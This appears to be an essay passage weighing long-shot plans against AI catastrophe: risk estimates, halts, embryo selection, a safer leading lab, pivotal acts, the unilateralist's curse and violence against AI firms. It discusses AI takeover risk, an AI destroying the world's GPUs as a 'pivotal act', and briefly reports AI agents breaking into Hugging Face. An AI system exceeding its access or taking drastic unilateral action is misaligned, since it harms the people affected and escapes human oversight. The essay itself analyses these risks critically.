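
In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. But p could still be above 10 percent, because governments might respond that way without the long shot. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they do, and that humanity's chance of survival is 80 percent if they do and 5 percent if they don't. Then p is 12.5 percent, which is high enough for the plan in the first table to do harm.

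Christiano's recent estimates cover shorter periods. He told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. He told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers go at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

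A 10 percent risk over one year doesn't imply a 90 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, because the danger continues after that year. Christiano's alarm led him to call for a pause, not a desperate gamble. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, which he expects to take months at least.

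Larger groups usually give lower estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, but the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk also asked 241 AI models the question, and their median answer was 10 percent. This adds little independent evidence, because the models probably learned from what people had written, including such surveys.

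Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey of AI researchers framed its questions. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions gave similar medians, with three at 5 percent and one at 10 percent. This makes it less likely that one odd phrase produced the result, but it can't show that AI researchers are good at forecasting extinction.

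Estimates seem to depend more on who answers than on the exact wording of the question. The audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a similar question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), but they had chosen to attend a discussion of the danger. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of the field, 59 respondents gave a median probability of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

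Discussion doesn't necessarily narrow disagreements about AI risk. In an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people with opposing views discussed why they disagreed. Afterwards, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

Some estimates also measure different outcomes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which the species could survive. An AI takeover that killed few people wouldn't count. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many published estimates give no time limit and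 that people define "doom" in different ways.

The next table treats several of these estimates as if they measured the same thing. It shows how dangerous a plan with a 0.5 percent rescue chance could be before it did more harm than good:

| Whose estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Highest acceptable ruin chance |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, without a strong policy response | Over 90% | Over 4.5% |
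| Christiano, if developers go as fast as they can | 50% | 0.5% |
| Summit attendees (median) | 25% | 0.17% |
| AI researchers (mean) | 16.2% | 0.10% |
| AI researchers (median) | 5% | 0.03% |
| Sceptical forecasters | 0.12% | 0.0006% |

Only people near the top of this table can justify a plan that is much more likely to ruin a world that would have survived than to rescue one that was doomed. The others may still have very strong reasons to act. At a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, a plan with a 5 percent rescue chance and a 0.5 percent ruin chance would raise humanity's chance of survival by almost one percentage point. That benefit is enormous and could justify a great deal of effort and money.

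### Whose survival counts

These estimates all treat humanity as the side that might lose. The answer changes if that side is the people now alive, who can expect to die even without AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) therefore argues that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, it ends ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the chance of this is x, launching it now raises average life expectancy if:

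(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on how many years the promised cure would add. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

Comparing an immediate launch with never launching leaves out the option to wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now but would fall to 5 percent after ten years of safety work. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of surviving the launch from 80 to 95 percent. But if people now alive die at a constant rate that gives them 40 more years on average, about 22 percent of them would die during the delay. Their life expectancy would be about 1,120 years with an immediate launch and 1,045 with the delay. Waiting for the same reduction in risk would raise their life expectancy only if it took less than about seven years.

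Bostrom's more detailed models usually favor short delays over long ones. He expects safety research to speed up once people can study the actual system, so he often finds it best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. The best delay is longer for people who are averse to risk and shorter for people who are old, sick or poor. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

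These calculations leave out future generations. If humanity would otherwise have a 90 percent chance of a long future, a launch with a 20 percent risk of extinction makes that future less likely, however much it offers people alive today. This is almost literally gambling for resurrection, since the gamblers expect to die anyway and people who don't yet exist would lose the most. Bostrom would add that other technologies could destroy humanity even if it avoids superintelligence, and that a well-aligned superintelligence could help prevent that. If those dangers left humanity only a 70 percent chance of a long future without superintelligence, even a launch with a 20 percent risk of extinction would improve its prospects.

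*Optimal timing for superintelligence* drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A critic in the paper's online discussion wrote that the calculation assumes away nearly all of the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it as a case for speed anyway. Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, but that this view could be part of a more plausible one. He has also said that the 97 percent figure concerns life expectancy and doesn't mean that such a risk would be acceptable.

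That defence is fair, but the surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient risks her own life and can refuse the operation, while whoever launches a superintelligence makes the choice for everyone, including young and healthy people who would gain by waiting.

The people who make that choice may also accept more risk than is good for humanity. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish decision-makers who value their own survival will accept a larger one. Better safety techniques could then lead them to take more risks, an effect called risk compensation, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of two racing states.

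The same conflict affects plans to slow AI down. A 50-year halt might greatly improve humanity's chance of survival, but at the death rate in Bostrom's simple model, about 71 percent of people alive today would die before it ended. The halt could therefore appeal to someone who cares about the species but seem disastrous to someone who hoped AI would save her own life.

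## Long-shot plans and what each one stakes

Some long-shot plans do much more damage than others when they fail. After Yudkowsky published his essay on dying with dignity, a reader argued that a cornered rat should always fight, and asked about "Hail Mary" strategies that people had earlier rejected as too risky. Yudkowsky asked whether these strategies had significant downsides. He wrote that he was a lot more cheerful about the ones that "don't explode when the passes fail" and so don't destroy the futures that still had hope.

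Other readers gave examples of both kinds. One suggested running for office in a small voting district, which would take four months at most. If the candidate lost, little else would change. Another could imagine a world war being a great thing, because each side would bomb the other's chip factories. Such a war would kill enormous numbers of people and might delay AI by only a decade.

A plan can be a long shot without having high variance. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of survival. A modest plan has a 1 percent chance of raising that to 80 percent and otherwise changes nothing. A drastic plan has a 10 percent chance of raising it to 80 percent, a 50 percent chance of cutting it to 5 percent, and a 40 percent chance of changing nothing. The drastic plan is ten times as likely to work, but it lowers humanity's average chance of survival to 18.5 percent, while the modest plan raises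 it to 20.6 percent. The standard deviation is about 22 percentage points for the drastic plan and 6 for the modest one.

If a plan's failure is harmless, the plan has no chance of causing ruin, so it helps whenever humanity's survival is less than certain. In practice, even a harmless plan uses people and money that might have done more good elsewhere.

### A worldwide halt

MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor training above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or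 the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Limits on computing power alone wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given level of ability. MIRI uses an estimate of a threefold reduction each year. After five years at that rate, a secret project could match an earlier system with less than half a percent of the computing power. The agreement therefore also restricts research.

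A halt could rescue a doomed world because it doesn't require anyone to know yet how to control a superintelligence. MIRI thinks researchers could easily need several generations to learn how. Governments might lift the limits once the field had years of success with alignment problems, strong controls on misuse were in place, and a closely monitored project was ready to continue.

The most likely failure is that governments never agree. Campaigners would lose time, money and perhaps some credibility, but AI development would continue much as it would have anyway.

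An agreement that starts and then fails could do far more harm. If only the careful developers stop, the others take the lead. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably gain a couple of years. Chips would also keep accumulating during a halt, so a restarted race could go faster than the original. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions, but countries could go further to disrupt a forbidden project, which might start a war.

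The halt could also help authoritarian governments. MIRI admits that they could misuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but sees a greater danger in a race that leaves a handful of people in control of superintelligence. *Alignment to Evil* warns that governments would probably set the terms for building superintelligence after the halt, and that authoritarians might capture the project. If they also learned to control the superintelligence, the result could be a lasting dystopia.

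Governments can lift a halt that turns out to be unnecessary, although that wouldn't bring back people who died waiting for cures, or undo a war. They could also begin by building what MIRI calls an "off switch", which means finding the relevant hardware, moving advanced work to monitored sites and agreeing who can order a shutdown. Building it doesn't commit anyone to using it, and it could also help with smaller AI accidents.

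AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends slowing the development of superintelligence rather than halting it completely. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

Plan A is designed to make the failure of a deal reversible. Each country's new data centres would have kill switches controlled by its rival, or would be built in third countries. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, for example, so that either could destroy the other's new computing power without starting a world war. MIRI's agreement would let existing chips stay in use. This makes the agreement easier to accept, but a country that broke it could move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, rebuilding might take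 a decade or more.

Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gives a deal of this kind a 35 to 40 percent chance of dissolving or becoming badly impaired within five years. He thinks this risk is a reason to keep improving AI cautiously during the deal, so that researchers have more useful systems if it ends early. Supporters of a complete halt reply that cautious improvement requires regulators to keep making difficult judgements about what is safe, while "don't train new AI" is a simple rule.

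By late 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to a halt. *Plan A* puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it among the ten main criticisms.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026), who leads the campaign group ControlAI, called for a ban without waiting for another warning shot. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes giving more than 200 briefings as the group's "one-man army" in Canada. Over 40 of the country's roughly 430 parliamentarians now publicly support ControlAI's statement. This is fast progress for one person, but the agreement depends on Washington and Beijing.

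Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the research organisation RAND advises the United States to keep its options open, partly by developing technology to verify possible agreements. A government could develop such technology without first deciding whether it wants a halt.

Time may be the larger obstacle. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) expects superintelligence perhaps by early 2028 if nobody slows development. On that schedule, many of the scenarios that require a pause require it within 6 to 12 months, which leaves very little time to negotiate a treaty. Jurkovic therefore favours persuading companies to pause without government involvement, or getting California to require a pause. He would lobby in Washington only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

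### Raising human intelligence

If alignment is too hard for today's researchers, smarter people might solve it. In 2022, Yudkowsky told a reader who asked about improving human abilities that he didn't think there would be time but favoured starting anyway. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) lists human intelligence amplification among the technologies researchers could develop during a global pause.

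The most practical method at present is embryo selection. Parents using in vitro fertilisation test several embryos and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. If the score predicts a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, a standard approximation is:

average gain in IQ = 15 × √(R²/2) × M

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and M is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the average of the group. R² is divided by two because embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people. With ten embryos and a score that predicts 10 percent of the differences in IQ, M is about 1.54 and the gain is about 5 points. A hundred embryos would raise the gain only to about 8 points.

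Gaining 5 IQ points won't turn a typical child into a great alignment researcher. The main effect would be at the top of the range, where the share of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple if a whole population gained 5 points. But that would require almost everyone to take part, and research ability depends on much more than IQ. Editing many genes at once might produce larger gains, with greater medical risks.

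Timing is a worse problem, because a child conceived at the end of 2026 would not turn 25 until 2052. In the AI Futures Project's slow scenario, superintelligence arrives 12 years before that, and on Jurkovic's timeline it arrives while the child is still a baby. Embryo selection can therefore help with alignment only if something else, such as MIRI's halt, delays superintelligence for decades. Brain implants or gene therapy for adults could work sooner, but nobody has shown that either can make healthy people much more intelligent.

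If the smarter people worked on making AI more powerful, the plan could damage a world that would otherwise have survived. In an unrestrained race, companies would offer them a lot of money to do so. The plan could also widen the gap between rich and poor, and a mistake in gene editing could harm a child and that child's descendants. These harms would be serious for the people affected, but they would appear slowly, and a society could stop using a method that went wrong. Embryo selection is therefore a good example of a long shot that adds little variance for humanity as a whole.

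It also needs few people to agree. Parents and doctors can go ahead wherever the law allows, though the child can't consent, and many countries ban editing embryos that will become children. In 2025, the American companies Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began offering embryo tests that include predictions of intelligence. These services for parents are far from a programme to produce alignment researchers.

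### Becoming the safer leader

Anthropic builds frontier AI because it thinks powerful AI is probably coming anyway, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. The company calls this a "calculated bet". *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes how the physicist Max Tegmark divides people worried about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race. The first group tends to think capitalism, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable.

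A safety-focused company could help by studying the most advanced systems, showing rivals that safeguards are practical, and speaking to governments with the authority of a leading developer. If it is far enough ahead, it can also stop just before building superintelligence and use its lead to work on alignment, which Alexander calls "burning" the lead. The company would use its near-superintelligent systems to do the research and then, just before a less careful rival catches up, release a system it hopes is aligned. Alexander considers this dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better plan if a global pause fails.

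Whether the bet helps depends on three quantities. Let w be the chance that the safer company reaches superintelligence first, and let a be the amount by which its care then reduces the risk of catastrophe. Let b be the amount by which its participation increases the risk, whoever wins. Then:

change in the risk of catastrophe = b − wa

The plan helps only if wa is greater than b. If the company has an even chance of finishing first, for example, its care must reduce the risk by more than twice what its participation adds.

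MIRI thinks a is close to zero because, in its view, nobody can yet control a superintelligence, so it doesn't matter who builds it. Anthropic's argument holds only if b is small, which is plausible if rivals would move just as fast without Anthropic. But another strong competitor can attract investment, spread techniques and make everyone else hurry. b is very hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the race would have gone without Anthropic.

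The company's incentives can also change as it grows. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that has supported much AI safety work, has grown too close to AI companies. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which gave more people a financial interest in its growth. Quoth the Raven (2026) reports in *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* that Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, called the company's safety efforts sincere but said that competition makes meaningful restraint difficult without broader coordination.

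In one sense, the plan has gone better than the other three, because Anthropic has reached the frontier. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on one index of AI capabilities and trails it by only three points on another. Public models don't show what companies have in private, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have a large lead that it could use for alignment work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AI. If he is right, a small lead adds little to *a*.

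The company can stop at any time, but it can't take back the techniques it has spread or the investment it has provoked. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) suggests a way to stop without permanently giving up its position. A leading company would announce that it had paused capability research, move the employees who did that work to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else paused. Anthropic's six-week delay was much more limited.

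Alexander mainly criticizes a different policy, in which a company stops alone and raises awareness without a plan for what happens if the race continues. Under Irving's version, the company loses less if the plan fails, because it keeps its staff and can rejoin the race. But it would have to decide whether ambiguous signs from its rivals meant they were pausing too, and Irving doubts that companies usually act on that kind of evidence.

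### A pivotal act

Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In discussions of AI, it usually means that the first group with a sufficiently powerful system uses it for one decisive action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Curing cancer wouldn't count, because somebody could still destroy the world with AI the next year. Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train such systems. He offers it as a rough guide to how much power the act would need, not as his plan.

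The act would save a world otherwise headed for catastrophe by ending the race before a careless developer won it. The group would need a system both powerful enough to overcome every other developer and safe enough to use. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2022 that no AI weak enough to be harmless could carry out the act. If the group misjudged its system, the attempt would cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

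The plan is least useful when people most want it, because if nobody can align a powerful AI, the group can't align its own. If alignment is easy, ordinary developers will probably manage it and the act is unnecessary. The plan helps mainly in between, when one very careful group can align its AI but its rivals can't, and even then the group has to know it is in that situation.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that even intending to shut down competitors by force does harm. A team with such a plan would find it hard to trust its own members. Outsiders would have good reason to treat the team as a threat, and might race harder or refuse to cooperate. Rival states might sabotage the project by hacking it or even attacking its data centres.

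Critch also rejected the argument that one group must act alone because governments won't act. He argued that a team with such a powerful system could use it to demonstrate the danger and then help governments enforce limits openly. He preferred to speak of pivotal outcomes and processes, in which many institutions make the world safe together.

Another critic compared AI with nuclear power plants, which get most of their safety from many layers of protection. A SWAT team that stormed the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but looking for one heroic act could distract people from building those layers.

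Defenders replied that general rules about complex systems don't determine what to do in an exceptional case. They expected AI to destroy the world by default and saw no smooth series of improvements that would prevent it. One added that several vaguely helpful plans, even combined, may not get humanity out of danger, so somebody has to explain how the dangerous period ends.

That is a reasonable demand of any plan, including Critch's. But it doesn't follow that a single group should end the danger by force. An enforced treaty could also end it, without the group having to trust an untested superintelligence.

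MIRI's public strategy has since moved in that direction. Its leaders now argue that whoever builds a superintelligence doesn't "have" it, because "the ASI has you", and they ask governments to stop everyone from building one. No leading company has announced a plan to disable its rivals by force. The safer-leader plan may still lead back to that idea, though, because a company that uses up its lead and releases an aligned superintelligence still has to prevent the rival just behind it from releasing a dangerous one.

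### How the plans compare

The entries for the halt list a refusal by governments separately from the collapse of an agreement because one could do much more harm than the other.

| Plan | Upside | Added downside | Reversibility | Who must consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Very large: it could buy decades, even if nobody can align AI yet | Small if governments refuse; large if a halt collapses, causes a war or helps authoritarians | High before adoption; afterwards, governments can lift limits but can't undo a war | The US and China first, then nearly every other country |
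| Raising human intelligence | Large but slow: it needs decades and probably a halt | Small for humanity, though individuals could suffer and some might speed up AI | Fairly high for society, low for a child whom editing harms | Parents, doctors and regulators; the child can't |
| Safer leader | Large if the company has a real lead and can use it to align AI | Large: it may speed up the race or build the dangerous system itself | Low: the company can stop, but its effects on rivals remain | The company and its investors, unless governments intervene |
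| Pivotal act | Very large: it would end the race at once | Extreme: a misjudged system or a war could destroy a world that would have survived | Almost none | Only the group that controls the AI |

The halt is a long shot partly because it needs consent, but that requirement also limits the damage, since the agreement never starts if Washington or Beijing refuses. Once a group has the AI for a pivotal act, it can proceed without anyone else's consent, so nobody else gets the chance to notice if the group has misjudged its system.

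## What many separate long shots add up to

The test for a long-shot plan compares trying one plan with trying none. But many people are worried about AI, and several may try something drastic at about the same time. Together, their plans can lower humanity's chance of survival even if each would have raised it on its own.

### How the chances combine

If one success is enough and failures are harmless, more attempts are better. Ten independent attempts with a 2 percent chance each have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one success. But if a single failure is fatal, ten attempts that each have a 5 percent chance of failing leave only about a 60 percent chance of survival.

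A drastic plan for AI may have both features. Suppose that n groups each try a plan, that the plans are independent, and that any ruin is final, even if another plan has already rescued the world. With p, g and h as the baseline survival probability, the rescue chance and the ruin chance:

chance of survival = (1 − h)ⁿ × [p + (1 − p)(1 − (1 − g)ⁿ)]

The first part is the chance that no plan causes ruin. The part in square brackets is the chance that the world was going to come through anyway or that at least one plan rescues it. The next table uses a baseline of 5 percent, a rescue chance of 0.5 percent and a ruin chance of 5 percent:

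| Number of plans | Chance that none causes ruin | Chance that the world is otherwise safe | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 66% | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 36% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 21% | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| 50 | 8% | 26.1% | 2.0% |

The chance of survival peaks at about eight plans because each plan that might work makes it more likely that the next one, if it backfires, will destroy a world that would have survived. With eight under way, the chance that the world is otherwise safe has risen from 5 to 8.7 percent, and at that level a ninth plan does slightly more harm than good.

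If 29 other groups are going ahead with their plans, a thirtieth plan lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone considering that plan could still conclude that it would help, even if she applied the single-plan test correctly, using the baseline of 5 percent. She needs to know what the other groups are doing, but people with drastic plans often have reasons to keep those plans secret.

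The damage is much greater if the pessimists have underestimated humanity's baseline chance. If that chance were 20 percent, thirty such plans would cut it to under 7 percent.

### Plans that succeed or fail together

Real plans are rarely independent. Two groups may rely on the same theory of alignment, for example, and then both are right or both are wrong. The effect of this depends on whether the plans share their way of succeeding or their way of causing ruin. For thirty plans with the same odds as before:

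| How the plans are linked | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Not linked | 3.9% |
| They cause ruin together or not at all, but succeed separately | 17% |
| They succeed together or not at all, but cause ruin separately | 1.2% |
| They succeed together and cause ruin together | 5.2% |

The best arrangement has many separate ways to succeed and only one way to cause ruin. Thirty teams that study different approaches to alignment but share a single decision about deployment come fairly close to this. If thirty companies rely on the same idea and each deploys its own system, they may be closer to the worst arrangement, because they would all fail if the idea is wrong, and any one of them could cause ruin.

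Coordination can make a group's results more variable. Suppose Fred Smith had divided FedEx's last $5,000 among ten employees, and each had staked $500 on a separate fair bet with a one in five chance of paying $2,500. To cover the $24,000 fuel bill, all ten would have had to win, which happens about once in ten million tries. One person staking the whole $5,000 at the same odds would have had a 20 percent chance of covering it. When a group's result is the sum of its members' results, separate gambles average out, so a side that needs a lot of variance has to agree on a single large bet.

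With AI, the results don't add up in this way, because one fatal accident can cancel everyone else's successes. Agreeing on a single plan therefore removes many chances of ruin, and it also lets the group choose carefully. If thirty groups pooled their efforts on one plan with a 2 percent chance of rescue and a 1 percent chance of ruin, humanity's chance would rise from 5 to 6.8 percent, which is higher than any number of the plans in the first table could achieve.

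### The unilateralist's curse

To pool their efforts, most groups have to give up their own plans. If they don't, the plans that go ahead will tend to be those whose supporters have misjudged them most. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone, and each acts on her own judgement of whether it would be good.

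One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century there were almost no wild rabbits there, although many people could have brought them. In 1859 a wealthy landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many other landowners had decided against importing them.

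To see how strong the effect is, suppose that an act has a true value of V, which is negative if the act is harmful. Each of N people estimates this value with an independent error, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each acts if her estimate is above zero. For a harmful act:

chance that somebody acts = 1 − [Φ(−V)]ᴺ

If V is −1, each person has only a 16 percent chance of mistaking the act for a good one. But the chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four people, 82 percent with ten and 97 percent with twenty. Nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards acting, but the most optimistic person decides for everyone.

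The same mathematics applies in reverse when any one person can block an act. If an act has a value of +1 and five people all have to agree to it, it goes ahead only 42 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A worldwide halt to AI development has this problem, while a pivotal act has the opposite problem that one group can go ahead without the others' agreement.

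The next table compares four ways for five people to decide:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful act (V = −1) goes ahead | Chance that a good act (V = +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | Over 99% |
| One person, chosen in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| A majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | Almost 0% | 42% |

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should reduce how often they act alone by enough to remove the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

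The simplest remedy is for people to share what they know before anyone acts. This often resolves the disagreement, but it takes time, and people may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone build a weapon. People can also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

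If they can't talk, each person can correct her own estimate. Her decision matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have probably judged the act to be harmful. She should therefore ask how good it is likely to be given that everyone else has decided against it. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because the winner has usually overestimated it most. In an example where the true value is as uncertain as each person's estimate of it, if only one person can act, she should go ahead if her estimate is above 0. With two people, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, above 1.

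The third way is to go along with the group while still disagreeing with it. People can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until scientists could discuss the dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing. The precedent is encouraging, although the scientists gave up only months of work.

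*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the mathematical result behind the curse applies only to people who don't correct their estimates, though people often describe the curse as a problem for any well-meaning group. In its example, 15 people each have a 75 percent chance of judging correctly whether publishing a paper would be good. If they each act on their own judgement, somebody will publish a harmful paper almost 99 percent of the time. If they are fully rational, each person who thinks the paper is good publishes it with a probability of only about 15 percent.

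This is an improvement, but somebody still publishes a harmful paper about 43 percent of the time, and about 18 percent of the time nobody publishes a good one. A majority vote would get the decision wrong less than 2 percent of the time, so even perfectly rational people do much better if they can talk to each other.

### Good acts that others would have blocked

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists some of the most admired people in history who acted without waiting for agreement. Harriet Tubman led enslaved people to freedom, Ignaz Semmelweis urged doctors to wash their hands, and Oskar Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a warning of an American missile attack in 1983 to be false. The essay argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule of deferring to others would mostly slow progress.

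Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most officials with access presumably thought leaking the papers would be wrong, so a vote among them would have stopped him. One answer is that the vote should have included the public, which might have supported him. Another is that people remember the times when acting alone worked well.

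A 2013 draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas) points out that many separate acts of defiance by scientists and inventors may have amounted to one large bet that innovation would be good for humanity. If so, that bet's success is much weaker evidence than thousands of independent successes would be.

The examples also differ from a drastic plan for AI. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were defending slavery or murder, whereas the principle concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. The people they rescued had good reason to want their help, and if they had failed, most of the world would have been no worse off. Semmelweis's colleagues could test his idea in one hospital and abandon it if it didn't work. The case for acting alone is strongest when an act is reversible and the people it puts at risk would agree to it, and a plan that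 could destroy humanity meets neither condition.

Petrov is the hardest case for the principle because the stakes were enormous and he had minutes to decide, but his choice made an irreversible act less likely. An employee who defies her employer by refusing to deploy a dangerous AI system is in a similar position, and the unilateralist's curse gives her little reason to go along with her colleagues.

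### Costs that fall on other people

A plan can fail without killing anyone and still make it harder for others to succeed. Suppose ten groups each try a stunt that makes governments 3 percent less likely to work with anyone worried about AI. Together, the stunts would reduce the chance of cooperation by about a quarter. Each group would see only its own small share of the damage, and groups that had behaved well would lose as much trust as those that hadn't.

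Plans also compete for people and money. Suppose humanity has a 5 percent chance of survival and a plan has a 0.1 percent chance of rescuing an otherwise doomed world. If the plan draws enough researchers away from steadier work to lower the existing chance from 5 to 4.85 percent, it does more harm than good. The harm is easy to miss because nobody can point to the discovery those researchers would have made.

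The most serious drawback is the risk to people who haven't agreed to bear it. Limited liability lets a bank's owners pass losses to others, but at least its lenders chose to lend. People who would die if a drastic AI plan went wrong haven't made any such choice, and nobody could compensate them.

It isn't obvious whose consent would be enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an act that only three people can carry out. Two of the three support it, so a vote among them would approve it, even though almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. Bostrom and colleagues also note that such a vote can be skewed, because some people who thought the act was wrong chose not to acquire the ability to do it. A vote among AI companies would be skewed in the same way, since people who think nobody should build superintelligence mostly don't found companies to build it.

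Supporters of drastic plans can reply that the public hasn't agreed to the risks of AI development either. That is a good reason to demand that the public have more say over what AI companies do. But a second group that acts without asking the same people adds to the risks they haven't agreed to.

### Violence against AI companies

Violence by individuals is the clearest example of a harmful act that one person can decide on alone. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. According to The Next Web (2026), investigators said his writings expressed a fear that AI would lead to human extinction.

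He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyer said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes an earlier alarm in November 2025. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to "murder people" at the company's offices. He had reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an internal dispute and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025.

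Fear of extinction doesn't explain all the violence connected with AI. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre.

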